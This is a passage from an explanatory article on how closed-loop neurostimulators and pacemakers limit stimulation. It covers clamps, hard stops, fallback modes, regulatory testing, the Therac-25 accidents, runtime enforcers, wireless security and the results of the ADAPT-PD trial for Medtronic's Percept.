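A limit tailored to the patient has to be adjustable, so it is usually a number in memory that a program compares with each request. *Controlling stimulation parameters of implanted tissue stimulators* describes two rules for out-of-range requests. The program can reject the request or clamp it to the nearest limit. In the earlier example, the present amplitude is 2 mA, the range is 1 to 3 mA and the request is for 4.2 mA. Rejecting the request leaves the amplitude at 2 mA, while clamping it raises the amplitude to 3 mA.

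NeuroPace uses a different rule in an optional feature that adapts the rate of stimulation to the rhythm of the patient's brain activity. If the calculated rate falls outside the clinician's minimum and maximum, the device uses a default rate. If the same rule applied to amplitude, with a default of 1.5 mA, the device would replace the 4.2 mA request with 1.5 mA. Only four people in NeuroPace's pivotal trial, or 2 per cent, used the feature.

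The best rule depends on why the request was out of range. A clamp is sensible if the patient needs strong stimulation and the controller has overshot. But if the controller has malfunctioned, a default would be safer, because a clamp may deliver the strongest stimulation allowed in response to a meaningless number.

In the 2006 application, the external controls can also block any increase, whatever its size, while the implant is not stimulating. Otherwise, a patient who felt nothing might keep pressing the button and then receive a strong dose when stimulation resumed.

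Software checks can run in the implant or in the clinician's programmer. Moffitt and colleagues describe four arrangements, which differ in which machine calculates the charge and which compares it with the limit. A programmer can intervene only while it is communicating with the implant, but a closed-loop controller keeps changing the stimulation between visits. A check in the programmer can still cover that period if it tests the highest setting the controller may reach. If the controller's upper bound were 3 mA, the programmer would have to check the charge density at 3 mA, even if the patient was receiving only 2 mA during the visit.

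Patients have a narrower range than clinicians. According to Marks and colleagues, a patient may be able to switch between programs, fine-tune the amplitude or trigger an emergency stop. Boston Scientific's *Physician Manual* tells physicians to set and verify the minimum and maximum amplitude on the patient's remote control, and to keep the default amplitude between them. The safety of the patient's range therefore depends on the physician setting it properly.

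### Hard stops and warnings

A hard stop blocks a setting or an output that would exceed a limit, while a warning threshold alerts the user, who may continue. In Boston Scientific's Vercise system for deep brain stimulation, the clinician's programmer displays a warning when a setting would take the charge density at a contact above 30 µC/cm², but the clinician can proceed. The *Vercise™ Neural Navigator Programming Manual* plots separate recommended limits for contacts of 6 mm² and 1.5 mm².

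A warning works only if somebody is there to read it. In the clinic, the person raising the amplitude sees the message and can reconsider, but a message on the clinician's screen has no effect when a controller raises the amplitude at night.

Moffitt and colleagues' patent adds a hard stop on charge density. They say earlier stimulators had hard stops on the total charge in a pulse but not on its density. This was tolerable because patients noticed side effects well before the stimulation could injure cells, which gave the clinician a reason to stop. Side effects depend mainly on the total charge, and older contacts were so large that a charge big enough to cause side effects still gave a low density. A smaller contact concentrates the same charge on less area, so damage can come before side effects do.

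Their example is a pulse of 5 mA lasting 150 µs, which carries 0.75 µC. On a 6 mm² contact, the charge density is 12.5 µC/cm², or 41 per cent of what a Shannon k of 1.75 allows at that size. On a 1.5 mm² contact, it is 50 µC/cm², or 82 per cent of the limit for that size. If a patient noticed nothing until the charge reached 1 µC, the large contact would be at 54 per cent of its limit and the small one 9 per cent over. The argument depends on Shannon's equation, which has the weaknesses described above, but the loss of margin follows from the smaller contact area.

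In this example, whether the hard stop blocks a pulse also depends on the formula behind it. A flat limit of 30 µC/cm² would block the 50 µC/cm² pulse on the small contact, but a limit of k = 1.75 would allow it. On the large contact, the two rules set almost the same limit.

In the patented design, the clinician can add a warning threshold and a second hard stop. The clinician's hard stop can't exceed the manufacturer's, and the warning threshold can't exceed the hard stop. Moffitt and colleagues expect some physicians to want the extra margin, because manufacturers typically set their hard stops at the upper end of the safe range.

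The limits can also differ between contacts. If a clinician is shifting current from one contact to the next and the second reaches its limit, the software holds it there and moves any further current to a third contact in the same direction. The stimulator could also detect which type of lead is attached and adjust the limits to match, so the clinician would not have to enter the contact sizes correctly.

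### Medtronic's Percept

Medtronic's adaptive mode requires the clinician to set both amplitude limits, based on levels that are safe for the individual patient, according to the FDA. The controller therefore always has limits, but the clinician decides how tight they are and can go as high as 25.5 mA. That maximum seems to reflect digital storage more than physiology, because it is 255 steps of 0.1 mA, and 255 is the largest number that fits in eight bits.

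The output hardware has to be able to deliver any amplitude a clinician may select, so it can't be keeping a particular patient below 2.28 mA, the average upper limit among Busch and colleagues' patients. The FDA lists the amplitude limits among the configurable parameters of the adaptive feature, which is firmware. The limits that matter most from day to day therefore appear to be software in the same implant as the controller.

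A patient who pauses the adaptive mode removes the controller from the feedback loop and returns to constant stimulation. This fallback suits Parkinson's disease because constant stimulation is already an established treatment, and switching the device off would let symptoms return. Constant stimulation also doesn't rely on the sensor, so pausing can help when a false reading is causing the problem.

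However, the patient first has to notice that something is wrong. Marks and colleagues also describe automatic fallback modes, which start when one of the controller's input signals takes an unexpected value.

### NeuroPace's RNS

NeuroPace's epilepsy stimulator, the RNS, monitors the brain continuously but stimulates only in bursts, so its limits cover how often it stimulates as well as how strongly.

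The software in the clinician's programmer blocks any setting that would exceed a charge density of 25 µC/cm². It calculates the density from the current, the pulse width and the area of the positive or negative electrode, whichever is smaller. NeuroPace recommends starting at 1 mA and 160 µs, which gives 0.5 µC/cm² through all four electrodes of one lead. The same settings would give about 2 µC/cm² through a single electrode, so the software has to account for which electrodes are active. A check during programming can be enough until the next visit because the controller determines when to stimulate but doesn't set the current or pulse width.

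When the device detects a suspicious pattern, it delivers a therapy of one or two bursts, then checks the brain activity again. If the pattern persists, it delivers the next therapy, up to five per episode. The clinician can also limit how many episodes the device treats in a day and choose what time that count resets.

These limits, together with the fixed burst settings, cap the daily charge. At the recommended 200 Hz and 100 milliseconds, a burst contains 20 pulses of 0.16 µC each. Five therapies of two bursts each deliver 200 pulses, or 32 µC per episode. If the limit were 1,000 episodes a day, for example, the device could deliver at most 0.032 coulombs a day, about a sixtieth of what a typical deep brain stimulator delivers.

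The episode count alone does not limit charge. If the clinician chose the longest burst (5 seconds) and the highest rate (333.3 Hz), the same 1,000 episodes could contain 83 times as many pulses.

The daily count is a state-dependent limit, and it can withhold treatment the patient needs. NeuroPace advises clinicians to set detection to occur early, and accepts that this usually produces many detections. If many occur in the morning and the daily limit is low, the device may not respond to a seizure in the evening.

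A patient can stop the therapy by holding a magnet over the implant. Therapy can resume when the patient removes the magnet. The magnet stop is itself a programmable setting, which the clinician can disable.

Some faults reset the RNS into a passive mode, in which it does not detect seizures, deliver therapy or store new recordings. The programmer displays the cause the next time someone connects it to the implant. The clinician can recover from some resets by reprogramming the device, but others may require replacing it.

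A reset prevents a faulty controller from stimulating but leaves the patient without responsive treatment. Percept's fallback continues treatment, but it needs a working pulse generator and a safe constant stimulation level.

### Which limits are separate hardware?

Series capacitors, the output stage and dedicated charge circuits can all limit stimulation without the controller's processor. The best descriptions of charge circuits come from patents, which don't establish what is inside the implants on sale. The limits that clinicians work with are mostly software. NeuroPace's density check runs in the programmer, while Percept's amplitude range and the RNS's episode count are settings in the implant, which also contains the controller.

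The hardware limits are also much looser than the stored bounds. An output stage with a full-scale current of 10 mA can deliver more than four times the average upper bound for Busch and colleagues' patients. If a fault affected both the controller and the stored bound, stimulation could rise far enough to cause side effects before the output stage stopped it.

A circuit could also enforce the tighter limit. Single and Karantonis suggest that their charge monitor could use the user's own maximum as its threshold, instead of a system-wide default. The hardware would then make the comparison, but clinicians would still need to be able to change the threshold, and a faulty program with access to the memory that stores it could change it too.

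## How are the limits tested and kept independent of the controller?

Before selling a closed-loop stimulator, a manufacturer has to show that its limits work, including when another part of the device has failed. Tests provide much of the evidence, but they can't cover every possible fault. Engineers therefore also try to separate the limiter from the controller so that one fault is unlikely to disable both.

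### What regulators and standards ask for

The main US reference is the FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices. It draws heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for controllers that adjust treatment using measurements of the patient. The guidance isn't binding, so manufacturers can take another approach if it meets the legal requirements. The FDA warns that implanted neurostimulators may raise issues outside the guidance, such as the effects of years of closed-loop use.

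The FDA recommends limits on what the device delivers, and gives the example of an anaesthesia machine whose controller should never supply gas with less than 21 per cent oxygen. The device should also alert the user when it has been at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching its target. Such an alert could help in cases like those Busch and colleagues found, where stimulation was stuck at a limit because the thresholds were wrong.

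Under the guidance, designers of the fallback should also consider how quickly a user can react, and the device shouldn't get in the way of a user who wants to take over. Marks and colleagues add that the fallback should continue until the log shows that the fault is gone and the conditions for automatic control hold again.

Those conditions are called entrance criteria. Marks and colleagues call the conditions that end automatic control exit criteria, a term the FDA uses for the information the device gives the user when that control ends. A spinal cord stimulator can run "trust checks" for electrical noise, a saturated amplifier, a broken wire or an impossible reading, such as a nerve response with a negative amplitude. If a check fails, the device can switch to a fixed output, which the designer has to choose. One option is the last amplitude that worked, but it may no longer suit a patient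 who has since changed posture, because posture alters the distance between the electrodes and the cord.

The FDA recommends a log of the system's variables, mode changes, clinician interventions and anything else needed to find the cause of a failure. After overstimulation, an investigator would want to know the amplitude the controller requested, the bounds in force and the current that reached the electrode. If the current matched an excessive bound, the fault would lie in the programming or the memory, while a current above the bound would point to the limiter or the output circuit. The investigator couldn't tell these cases apart if the device recorded only its settings.

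Three other standards fill in the rest:

- ISO 14971 covers risk management. The manufacturer lists hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, adds protections and checks that they work. The standard prefers a safe design to an added protective measure, and a protective measure to a warning.
- IEC 62304 covers software development, with stricter requirements for software that could cause more serious harm. A protective measure outside the software can move it into a less demanding class, which gives manufacturers a practical reason to build one.
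- ISO 14708-3 covers implanted neurostimulators specifically, and includes the limit on direct current described earlier.

Marks and colleagues' paper is the fullest attempt to apply this framework to neurostimulators. It is a tutorial, and its authors include employees of Medtronic and Saluda, so its descriptions of the safeguards in commercial devices are not an independent test of those safeguards.

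### Testing one fault at a time

The FDA distinguishes verification, which shows that a device meets its specifications, from validation, which shows that the specifications meet users' needs. Verification might show that output never exceeds an upper bound of 3 mA. Validation would have to show that clinicians can choose a suitable bound and understand what the device does when output reaches it.

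In single-fault testing, engineers introduce one failure and check that the patient would remain safe. They might disconnect the sensor, short a transistor, stop the clock or corrupt a number in memory. Testing one fault at a time makes sense if faults are independent, because two rare failures are then very unlikely to occur together.

A broken limiter can undermine this reasoning. The limiter is idle while the controller works properly, so its failure may go unnoticed. If the controller goes wrong three years later, the patient is exposed to two faults, although only one is new. A device therefore needs to detect failed protections as well as failed controllers. Saluda's charge monitor, for example, has a separate check on its clock. NeuroPace's epilepsy stimulator resets itself if it detects a leak of direct current. Interference from electrosurgery can trigger this reset.

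The FDA also asks manufacturers to consider interactions between faults. It recommends tests with sensor noise and dropouts, actuator failures and worst-case delivery rates. It also recommends an analysis showing that the device meets its specifications across all combinations of adjustable settings. Percept's two amplitude bounds alone have 32,896 valid combinations if each moves in steps of 0.1 mA from 0 to 25.5 mA, and the clinician can also adjust thresholds, delays and ramp times.

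Manufacturers can use mathematical models to cover more of this range. The guidance describes analysis of the equations, simulation of both device and patient, and hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects real equipment to a simulated patient. This last method lets engineers simulate a dangerous response repeatedly without putting anyone at risk, but the results depend on how accurately the simulated patient represents a real one.

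### What Percept's approval required

When Medtronic applied for US approval of Percept's adaptive mode, it submitted no new laboratory or animal studies. The FDA's summary marks both as not applicable. The implants were already on the market, and the FDA accepted that earlier laboratory and animal studies still supported their safety.

The implants already contained a dormant adaptive algorithm that earlier approvals had not covered. For the 2025 approval, Medtronic tested the changed programming software. It also ran regression tests, connecting the new programmers to unchanged implants to check that existing functions still worked. Medtronic also tested whether electromagnetic interference could stop the device from detecting brain activity properly, because an adaptive device may respond to interference by changing the stimulation.

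Reusing old evidence is reasonable for the maximum pulse, because constant stimulation could already use any amplitude that the adaptive mode can reach. But the algorithm introduces new movements between amplitudes and new ways to choose the wrong one, and evidence on those had to come from software tests and patients. The supporting trial enrolled 85 people at ten centres, and the feature had been on sale in Japan since May 2020.

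A trial of that size can reveal common problems but can easily miss rare ones. Even if a fault had affected none of the 85 patients, its true rate could be as high as about 3.5 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The public summary doesn't describe a test in which engineers made the controller request too much current and checked that the clinician's bounds held. Medtronic may have done one during software verification, but a reader of the summary can't tell how hard anyone tried to break the limiter.

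The technical limits did not cover one known hazard. If a patient has two neurostimulators, a Percept can sense stimulation from the other implant and respond to it as though it were brain activity. The trial excluded patients with more than one neurostimulator, and the manufacturer instructs clinicians in the labelling not to use the adaptive mode in them. This protection depends on a person following an instruction, the kind of measure ISO 14971 ranks last among risk controls.

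### A research device with a short menu

*DyNeuMo Mk-1* (Zamora, Toth and colleagues, 2022) describes a research stimulator with a different kind of limit. Its algorithm selects from stimulation programs that a clinician has already set up, rather than requesting an amplitude. The stimulator adapts to the time of day and to the patient's movements, which it measures with an accelerometer.

The hardware can deliver 15 mA with a pulse width of 450 µs, or 6.75 µC per phase. On a standard deep brain contact, that is 112.5 µC/cm², nearly four times the usual charge density limit. But the motion algorithm can select only between two prepared programs, with a third as the fallback. If all three are safe, the algorithm can't create an unsafe setting by combining a high amplitude from one with a long pulse from another.

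A short menu is also easy to test, because three programs have only six possible transitions and engineers can try every one. Safe programs can still cause trouble if the device switches between them too quickly, so the team added ramps and timing interlocks. These prevent repeated switching when a movement falls near the boundary between two categories. The device also turns off motion control while charging, and a manual command overrides the automatic ones.

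Like Medtronic, the team built on an existing stimulator, the Picostim, and reused its test protocols and reports for functions such as stimulation and telemetry. The team focused its new tests on the accelerometer, the adaptive algorithm and the added protections. The device responded to a sudden movement in under 15 milliseconds, meeting its 20-millisecond requirement.

The first human test involved one woman with cervical dystonia, a disorder that twists the neck. She wore the device outside her body for six days and had no significant adverse events. The test showed that the arrangement could work in a patient, but not how often it would fail.

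Choosing from a menu of programs makes the controller less flexible. Two motion states may be enough for sitting and walking, but a controller that has to follow gradual changes in symptoms would need many more programs or a continuous range.

### Formal proofs for pacemakers

Formal methods use mathematics to show that a property holds in every case a model allows, including any that testers did not think of. Most of the relevant work on implants concerns pacemakers, which send an electrical pulse when the heart fails to beat in time.

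In model checking, a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers turned a published Boston Scientific specification into a pacemaker model with states and clocks, then checked it against a simple model heart that behaved at random. An Oxford group later built a more realistic heart with 33 nodes, but tested the pacemaker on it by simulation, which covers only some of the possible behaviour. A model checker suited to such detailed hearts could handle a conduction system of only 16 cells. Researchers could therefore check the pacemaker fully only with a crude heart, and a real heart may change in ways that either model leaves out.

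Pinisetty and colleagues avoid modelling the heart by placing an enforcer between it and the pacemaker. In each cycle, the enforcer reads the heart's signals, corrects them if necessary and passes them to the pacemaker. It then reads the pacemaker's response, corrects that if necessary and passes it to the heart. It applies five rules:

- The pacemaker must not pace the upper and lower chambers at the same moment.
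- A beat of the lower chambers must follow a beat of the upper ones within a set time.
- A beat of the upper chambers must follow a beat of the lower ones within a set time.
- Two beats of the lower chambers must be at least a minimum time apart.
- Two beats of the lower chambers must be no more than a maximum time apart.

Suppose the minimum is 500 milliseconds and the maximum 1,200, corresponding to 120 and 50 beats a minute. If the pacemaker tries to pace after 300 milliseconds, the enforcer blocks the pulse. If the pacemaker has produced nothing when the maximum is about to run out, the enforcer adds a pulse. Unlike a clamp, the enforcer can therefore act when the controller produces nothing.

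The rules can also conflict. Suppose the second rule requires the lower chambers to beat within 150 milliseconds of the upper ones, and the enforcer receives a signal from the upper chambers 200 milliseconds after the last lower beat. The second rule then requires a lower beat by 350 milliseconds, but the fourth forbids one before 500, so no pacing decision can satisfy both. To prevent this conflict, the enforcer has to discard the early signal before it reaches the pacemaker, so it must control the pacemaker's inputs as well as its outputs.

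An earlier paper, *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016), proves the general condition that an enforcer exists only if every permitted state has at least one permitted next step. Its method removes states without one, then repeats the search, because removing a state can create new dead ends. For some rules, this leaves nothing usable, so no enforcer exists.

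For rules that pass, the proof shows that the enforcer's output always obeys them, whatever the pacemaker does. The enforcer makes changes only when needed and responds within the same cycle. The proof doesn't show that the rules are medically sufficient. It assumes that the sensors report real events and that the pacemaker program finishes each cycle.

Enforcement added modestly to computing time, lengthening the average cycle by about 12 to 39 per cent across the examples on a small 1 GHz processor. For a pacemaker paired with a deliberately faulty heart model, the average cycle rose by 12 per cent, from 9.2 to 10.3 microseconds. That test enforced only two rules, which kept the signals for the two pairs of chambers from coinciding. The enforcer had 35 lines of code, compared with 271 for the pacemaker. It is therefore much easier to check, though a commercial pacemaker would have far more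 code than this model.

In that implementation, the enforcer calls the pacemaker program and waits for it to return. If the program never returns, the enforcer can't check the output. *Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* (2019) moves the enforcer into hardware built for each patient. The researchers verified the hardware with a model checker and reported minimal time and power overhead. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) extends enforcement to systems whose quantities change continuously, and its enforcer can insert events between the controller's cycles.

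Neurostimulators have nothing as well developed. *A Systematic Review on the Applications of Uppaal*, which covers a widely used model checker, includes deep brain stimulation controllers among its medical examples. The FDA's summary for Percept lists tests and software documentation but no formal proof.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to prove. A pacemaker deals with distinct beats, and doctors can state many of its duties as time intervals. Specifying how a given beta rhythm should change the stimulation for every patient would be much harder. But an engineer could prove that a limiter never passes an amplitude above its stored bound without settling that question. This narrower proof would be useful as long as the limiter keeps running and the bound stays correct.

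### Degrees of independence

Whether the limiter keeps running depends on what it shares with the controller. The table compares four arrangements, with the most separate first.

| Separation | Example | Controller faults it can contain | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate circuit | Saluda's charge monitor | Wrong requests, crashes and corrupted code | A shared power or clock fault, or wrong information about the output |
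| Separate processor | The motion classifier of Zamora and colleagues | Wrong requests and crashes | A shared power fault, or unsafe stored programs |
| Separate code on one processor | The pacemaker enforcer of Pinisetty and colleagues | Wrong requests from a program that still runs | A processor crash, a hang or memory corruption |
| Stored value the controller can't write | A clinician's amplitude range in protected memory | Attempts to exceed or change the range | A fault in the code that reads and applies the value |

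The motion classifier runs inside the accelerometer chip and communicates with the stimulator's main processor through only two signal lines. Each signal selects a prepared program, so the classifier cannot send a new amplitude over those lines, however badly it fails. The main processor, however, controls the stimulation and could deliver the wrong program by itself.

Making the limit read-only only partly protects it. With a read-only upper bound of 3 mA, for example, the controller can't raise its own limit, but a fault could still make the processor skip checking the stimulation amplitude against it.

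Regulators can treat components as separate even when they share a device. Marks and colleagues describe automated insulin systems, in which a sensor measures blood sugar and an algorithm controls a pump. The FDA reviews the sensor, algorithm and pump as separate components, often from different companies. A new algorithm needs a clinical trial, typically with hundreds of people over three months, while a pump needs only bench and usability tests. Yet in every such system on the US market, the algorithm runs in the pump's firmware. Separate review helps companies replace one part at a time, but it doesn't establish whether a software crash could affect both the algorithm and the pump's limits.

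### Common-cause failure and the Therac-25

A common-cause failure disables both the controller and its limiter, and even a small chance of one can account for most of the risk that both fail. Suppose each component has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Adding a one in 100,000 chance of a fault that disables both, such as a bad clock or corrupted memory, raises the total to about 11 in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared fault, so making either component more reliable on its own would barely help.

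The best-known medical example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons directly or use a much stronger electron beam to produce X-rays. In X-ray mode, equipment in the beam's path had to convert the beam to X-rays and spread it before it reached the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to stop the beam if this equipment was in the wrong position. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection.

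In two accidents in Texas, the operator entered X-ray mode by mistake and quickly corrected it to electron mode. If the correction came within about eight seconds, while the machine was setting its magnets, part of the software did not register it. The machine could then fire with a beam meant for one mode and equipment positioned for the other. It displayed a cryptic error code that operators were used to dismissing, and let them continue by pressing one key.

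A different bug contributed to a later overdose in Washington State. The software checked the position of the equipment only when a one-byte counter was not zero. The counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and if the operator pressed a button at that moment, the software skipped the check.

The Therac-20 also had the first of these bugs. Users at the University of Chicago had noticed that unusual data entry sometimes blew its fuses, but nobody received an overdose as a result, because the circuits stopped the beam without having to detect the software error. When the manufacturer left that protection out of the Therac-25, the same kind of error became lethal. Its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 had excluded residual programming errors.

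A closed-loop stimulator's pulses are far less dangerous than a misdirected radiation beam. The stimulator also has some hardware protection, but the limits imposed by its capacitors and output stage are too loose to replace the clinician's range.

Pinisetty and colleagues (2017) note that manufacturers have recalled many implanted devices, including pacemakers, because their embedded software failed. The FDA asks any company that reuses a marketed component in a closed-loop device to check that component's recalls and incident reports. A sensor or pulse generator with an acceptable record under manual control may need to be more accurate when an algorithm acts on every reading.

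### Changing the limits from outside

Clinicians need to change limits after surgery, so modern implants accept new settings by radio. Zamora and colleagues' device can communicate from over a metre away. Anyone with access to such a link, or to a clinician's account, might be able to change the limits meant to contain the controller, and an honest mistake can also change them.

Firmware updates can change more of a device than its settings can. Medtronic's 2025 application included a new ability to update the firmware of Percept PC implants already in patients. This can repair a fault without surgery, but a bad update could change both the controller and a firmware limiter. Marks and colleagues write that researchers can use data from many patients to improve the control algorithm in NeuroPace's system and send the new version to implants. They recommend keeping the basic functions locked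 and agreeing on a plan with the FDA before making later changes to any AI model. If a new model performs worse, the device should raise an alert, request human review or return to a validated fallback.

Strong security can shorten an implant's battery life. *Can Formal Security Verification Really Be Optional?* identifies limited power, storage and computing capacity as major constraints, and examines the protocols that implants use to check who is communicating with them. A designer can require authentication for every new setting and a valid digital signature for every update. The implant can also compare its stored limits before and after an update and keep automatic control off if they differ unexpectedly. An emergency doctor may still need quick access to a patient's device, so locking everyone out could also cause harm.

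A limiter can help even if an attacker gets past authentication. In a simulation in *Resilient Control Under Side-Channel Compromise for IoMT Devices*, an attacker with stolen credentials commanded a heart rate of 300 beats a minute, and a safety layer reduced the command to 140. The result shows that the simulated rate stays at or below 140 if the attacker can't alter the safety layer. A resting patient whose heart ran at 140 for hours could still be harmed, so the paper goes too far in calling physical harm from such commands "mathematically impossible".

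The hardware enforcer for pacemakers, which has a similar purpose, can block a dangerous output immediately, whereas a monitor that only issues a warning leaves time for an attack to succeed before anyone responds. The enforcer's designers would still have to decide who may change its rules. If clinicians can change them from their ordinary accounts, an attacker who steals one of those accounts can too. But a patient whose needs change may require surgery to replace the device if nobody can change the rules.

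A sensible compromise is to let the clinician adjust a narrow range by radio but fix an outer limit in hardware. A stolen account or faulty update could then raise stimulation only to the outer limit. But that limit, like the output stage's, would be too loose to prevent side effects in most patients.

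## What do the controllers do inside the limits, and are any of them learned?

The controllers in the main approved devices are short, explicit rules that a clinician could work through by hand. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review, cautions that closed-loop stimulation doesn't necessarily involve AI, and distinguishes fixed thresholds and conventional control rules from models that learn from data. Researchers have also built learned controllers, but most of the recent ones have stimulated only a simulated brain.

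### Percept's threshold rules

Percept's controller raises the amplitude when the chosen brain rhythm is strong and lowers it when the rhythm is weak. In dual-threshold mode, it does not change the amplitude while the rhythm's power lies between the clinician's two thresholds. The clinician can also make the controller wait up to six minutes after the power crosses a threshold, so a brief spike has no effect.

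Suppose the amplitude limits are 2.1 and 3.0 mA, and a full ramp takes 2.5 minutes up and 5 minutes down, which are typical settings. A patient is receiving 2.4 mA when a dose of medication wears off and beta power rises above the upper threshold. After the delay, the amplitude climbs by 0.36 mA a minute. If beta power drops back between the thresholds after one minute of climbing, the amplitude stays at 2.76 mA. If beta power remains high, the amplitude reaches 3.0 mA after 100 seconds and stops there. When the next dose takes effect and beta power falls below the lower threshold, the amplitude falls at half that rate.

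Single-threshold mode has no middle zone, so stimulation is always moving towards one of the limits or staying there. The ramps are typically much faster, at a quarter of a second, so the mode behaves almost like a switch between two amplitudes. It also reads the brain signal 20 times a second, versus five in dual-threshold mode.

Neither rule changes its own thresholds. If the patient's rhythm weakens over the years, the controller keeps comparing it with the old thresholds until a clinician enters new ones.

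### Detecting a seizure and holding a nerve response

NeuroPace's epilepsy stimulator makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to stimulate. One of its detection tools measures "line length", the sum of the absolute changes between successive samples of the recording. Samples of 0, 1, 0 and 1 give a line length of 3, while 0, 5, −5 and 5 give 25, so the measure grows when activity becomes faster or larger. The device compares the recent line length with a longer-term average. If the difference exceeds a threshold set by the clinician, it delivers the burst the clinician has programmed.

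NeuroPace reported in 2025 that seizures had fallen by a median of 82 per cent after three years in its post-approval study of 324 patients. Everyone in the study had the device, so the figure also includes any effect of medication changes and of people choosing surgery when their seizures were at their worst.

Closed-loop spinal cord stimulators adjust continuously. Each pulse makes nerve fibres in the cord fire, and nearby electrodes record their combined response. In the terms that Marks and colleagues use, the device compares this response with a "setpoint", and the difference is the "error". A simple controller of this kind follows one line of arithmetic:

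next current = present current + G × (target response − measured response)

G is a fixed number that sets how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose the target is 40 µV, G is 0.02 mA per microvolt and the current is 6 mA. The patient coughs, the cord moves closer to the electrodes, and the response jumps to 65 µV. The error is −25 µV, so the controller cuts the current by 0.5 mA, to 5.5 mA. As the response approaches 40 µV, the corrections shrink. If G is too large, the controller overshoots and the current can oscillate.

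### How well Percept's rules worked in ADAPT-PD

ADAPT-PD, the trial behind Percept's approval, is the main evidence on the threshold rules. Its 85 participants already had the implant and were stable on constant stimulation. The main group had 68 people, and the other 17 used directional contacts. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) covers only the main group, while the FDA covers both.

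At screening, 12 of the 85 lacked a usable brain signal. Those who continued spent about a month on constant stimulation, then up to two months having the adaptive settings adjusted. Of the 60 who reached the evaluation, 43 used both adaptive modes for 30 days each, in random order, and 17 used the only mode that suited them.

The random order makes it fair to compare the two adaptive modes with each other, but it doesn't cover the more important comparison with constant stimulation, which always came first. Participants also knew when they had moved to adaptive stimulation, although not which mode they were in, so their expectations may have influenced their symptom diaries.

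The table gives results for the main group. Good "on" time is when symptoms are controlled without troublesome involuntary movements, and "off" time is when symptoms return. Both are measured in hours.

| Result, compared with constant stimulation | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Good "on" time per day | +0.6 hours | +1.3 hours |
| "Off" time per day | −0.7 hours | −1.6 hours |
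| Participants who met the success criterion | 79% | 91% |
| Electrical energy delivered | −15% | −13% |
| Median change in battery life per year of use | −4% | +5% |
| Participants who preferred it to their earlier treatment | 22 of 33 | 28 of 40 |

The FDA treats a change of one hour a day in "on" or "off" time as clinically significant, and only the dual threshold exceeded that. Its gain was 1.3 hours with a standard error of 0.5, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.3 hours.

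Quality of life hardly changed. Clinicians rated participants' movement on a standard 132-point scale, and scores were on average 2.6 points worse in dual-threshold mode (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.9). The difference is small, but in the opposite direction from the diary results.

Participants counted as successes if they lost no more than two hours of good "on" time a day. The original limit was one standard deviation, calculated from the trial's own data, but the FDA found that this violated the assumptions of the planned statistical test. The two-hour limit is stricter, but it can't support a formal test because it was chosen after the trial.

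The rates also exclude people who found a mode unacceptable during the adjustment period, 8 of 43 for the single threshold and 6 of 46 for the dual. Including them lowers the success rates to 64 per cent for the single threshold and 79 per cent for the dual.

The journal article reports the 15 per cent reduction in stimulation energy in single-threshold mode with a nominal P value of 0.01, while the FDA considers the savings in both modes too small to matter clinically. Although stimulation used less energy in single-threshold mode, the battery drained slightly faster than with constant stimulation, partly because frequent sampling also uses power.

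During the adjustment period, 39 of 70 participants had stimulation-related side effects, mostly involuntary movements or worse Parkinson's symptoms, compared with 17 of 60 in the evaluation period. Reprogramming, switching modes or pausing the adaptive feature resolved most of these problems. In the later, optional follow-up, one participant had a fall and a spinal fracture that the investigators classed as serious and device-related.

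The clinicians' limits applied throughout, and were on average 0.9 mA apart in dual-threshold mode and 0.8 mA apart in single-threshold mode. The FDA decided that the benefits probably outweighed the risks for carefully selected patients, but it could not tell from the trial whether adaptive stimulation works better than constant stimulation. Of the 45 people in the main group who reached the evaluation, 44 chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

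### A stimulator as a learning agent

Medtronic engineers borrowed the idea of a learning agent from AI research more than a decade before that approval, in *A translational platform for prototyping closed-loop neuromodulation systems* (Afshar, Khambhati and colleagues, 2013). Such an agent senses its surroundings, acts on them and uses the results to improve. In this case the surroundings were the nervous system, and people did much of the learning. Researchers studied the recordings, marked examples of different brain states and revised the algorithm.

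The algorithm had a classifier, which estimated the state of the brain, and a control policy, which chose the stimulation for that state. The classifier was learned from the marked examples, but the researchers wrote the policy by hand.

During development, the policy ran on a computer outside the body. The implant sent its recordings by radio, and the computer usually returned new settings within half a second. The policy could choose settings only within boundaries the researcher had set in advance. If the policy behaved unexpectedly, the external equipment returned the implant to a safe stimulation program. That fallback depended on the external equipment detecting the problem and on the radio link working.

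When researchers were satisfied with an algorithm, they could load it into the implant itself. The firmware kept the code that delivered therapy separate from the classifier and policy, so a new algorithm didn't require new therapy code.

The team tested the system in one sheep over 15 months, with electrodes in the hippocampus, a brain region often involved in epilepsy. Moderate stimulation lowered beta activity from about 2.7 µV at rest to 1.5 µV. Stronger stimulation could cause after-discharges, bursts of seizure-like activity that raised beta activity to about 30 µV. These never occurred with stimulation below 1.5 V, occasionally occurred between 1.5 and 1.7 V, and always occurred above 1.7 V.

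None of this required a charge near the usual limit for tissue damage. The pulses lasted 300 µs. Even at the low impedance of 500 ohms that Medtronic assumes in its safety calculations, a 1.7 V pulse delivers about 1 µC, or 17 µC/cm² on a standard contact, so a limiter set at 30 µC/cm² would have allowed it.

In this sheep, beta power was highest during an after-discharge, so Percept's simple threshold rule would have added stimulation at the worst moment. Marks and colleagues warn that the response to stimulation may not consistently rise or fall as the dose increases.

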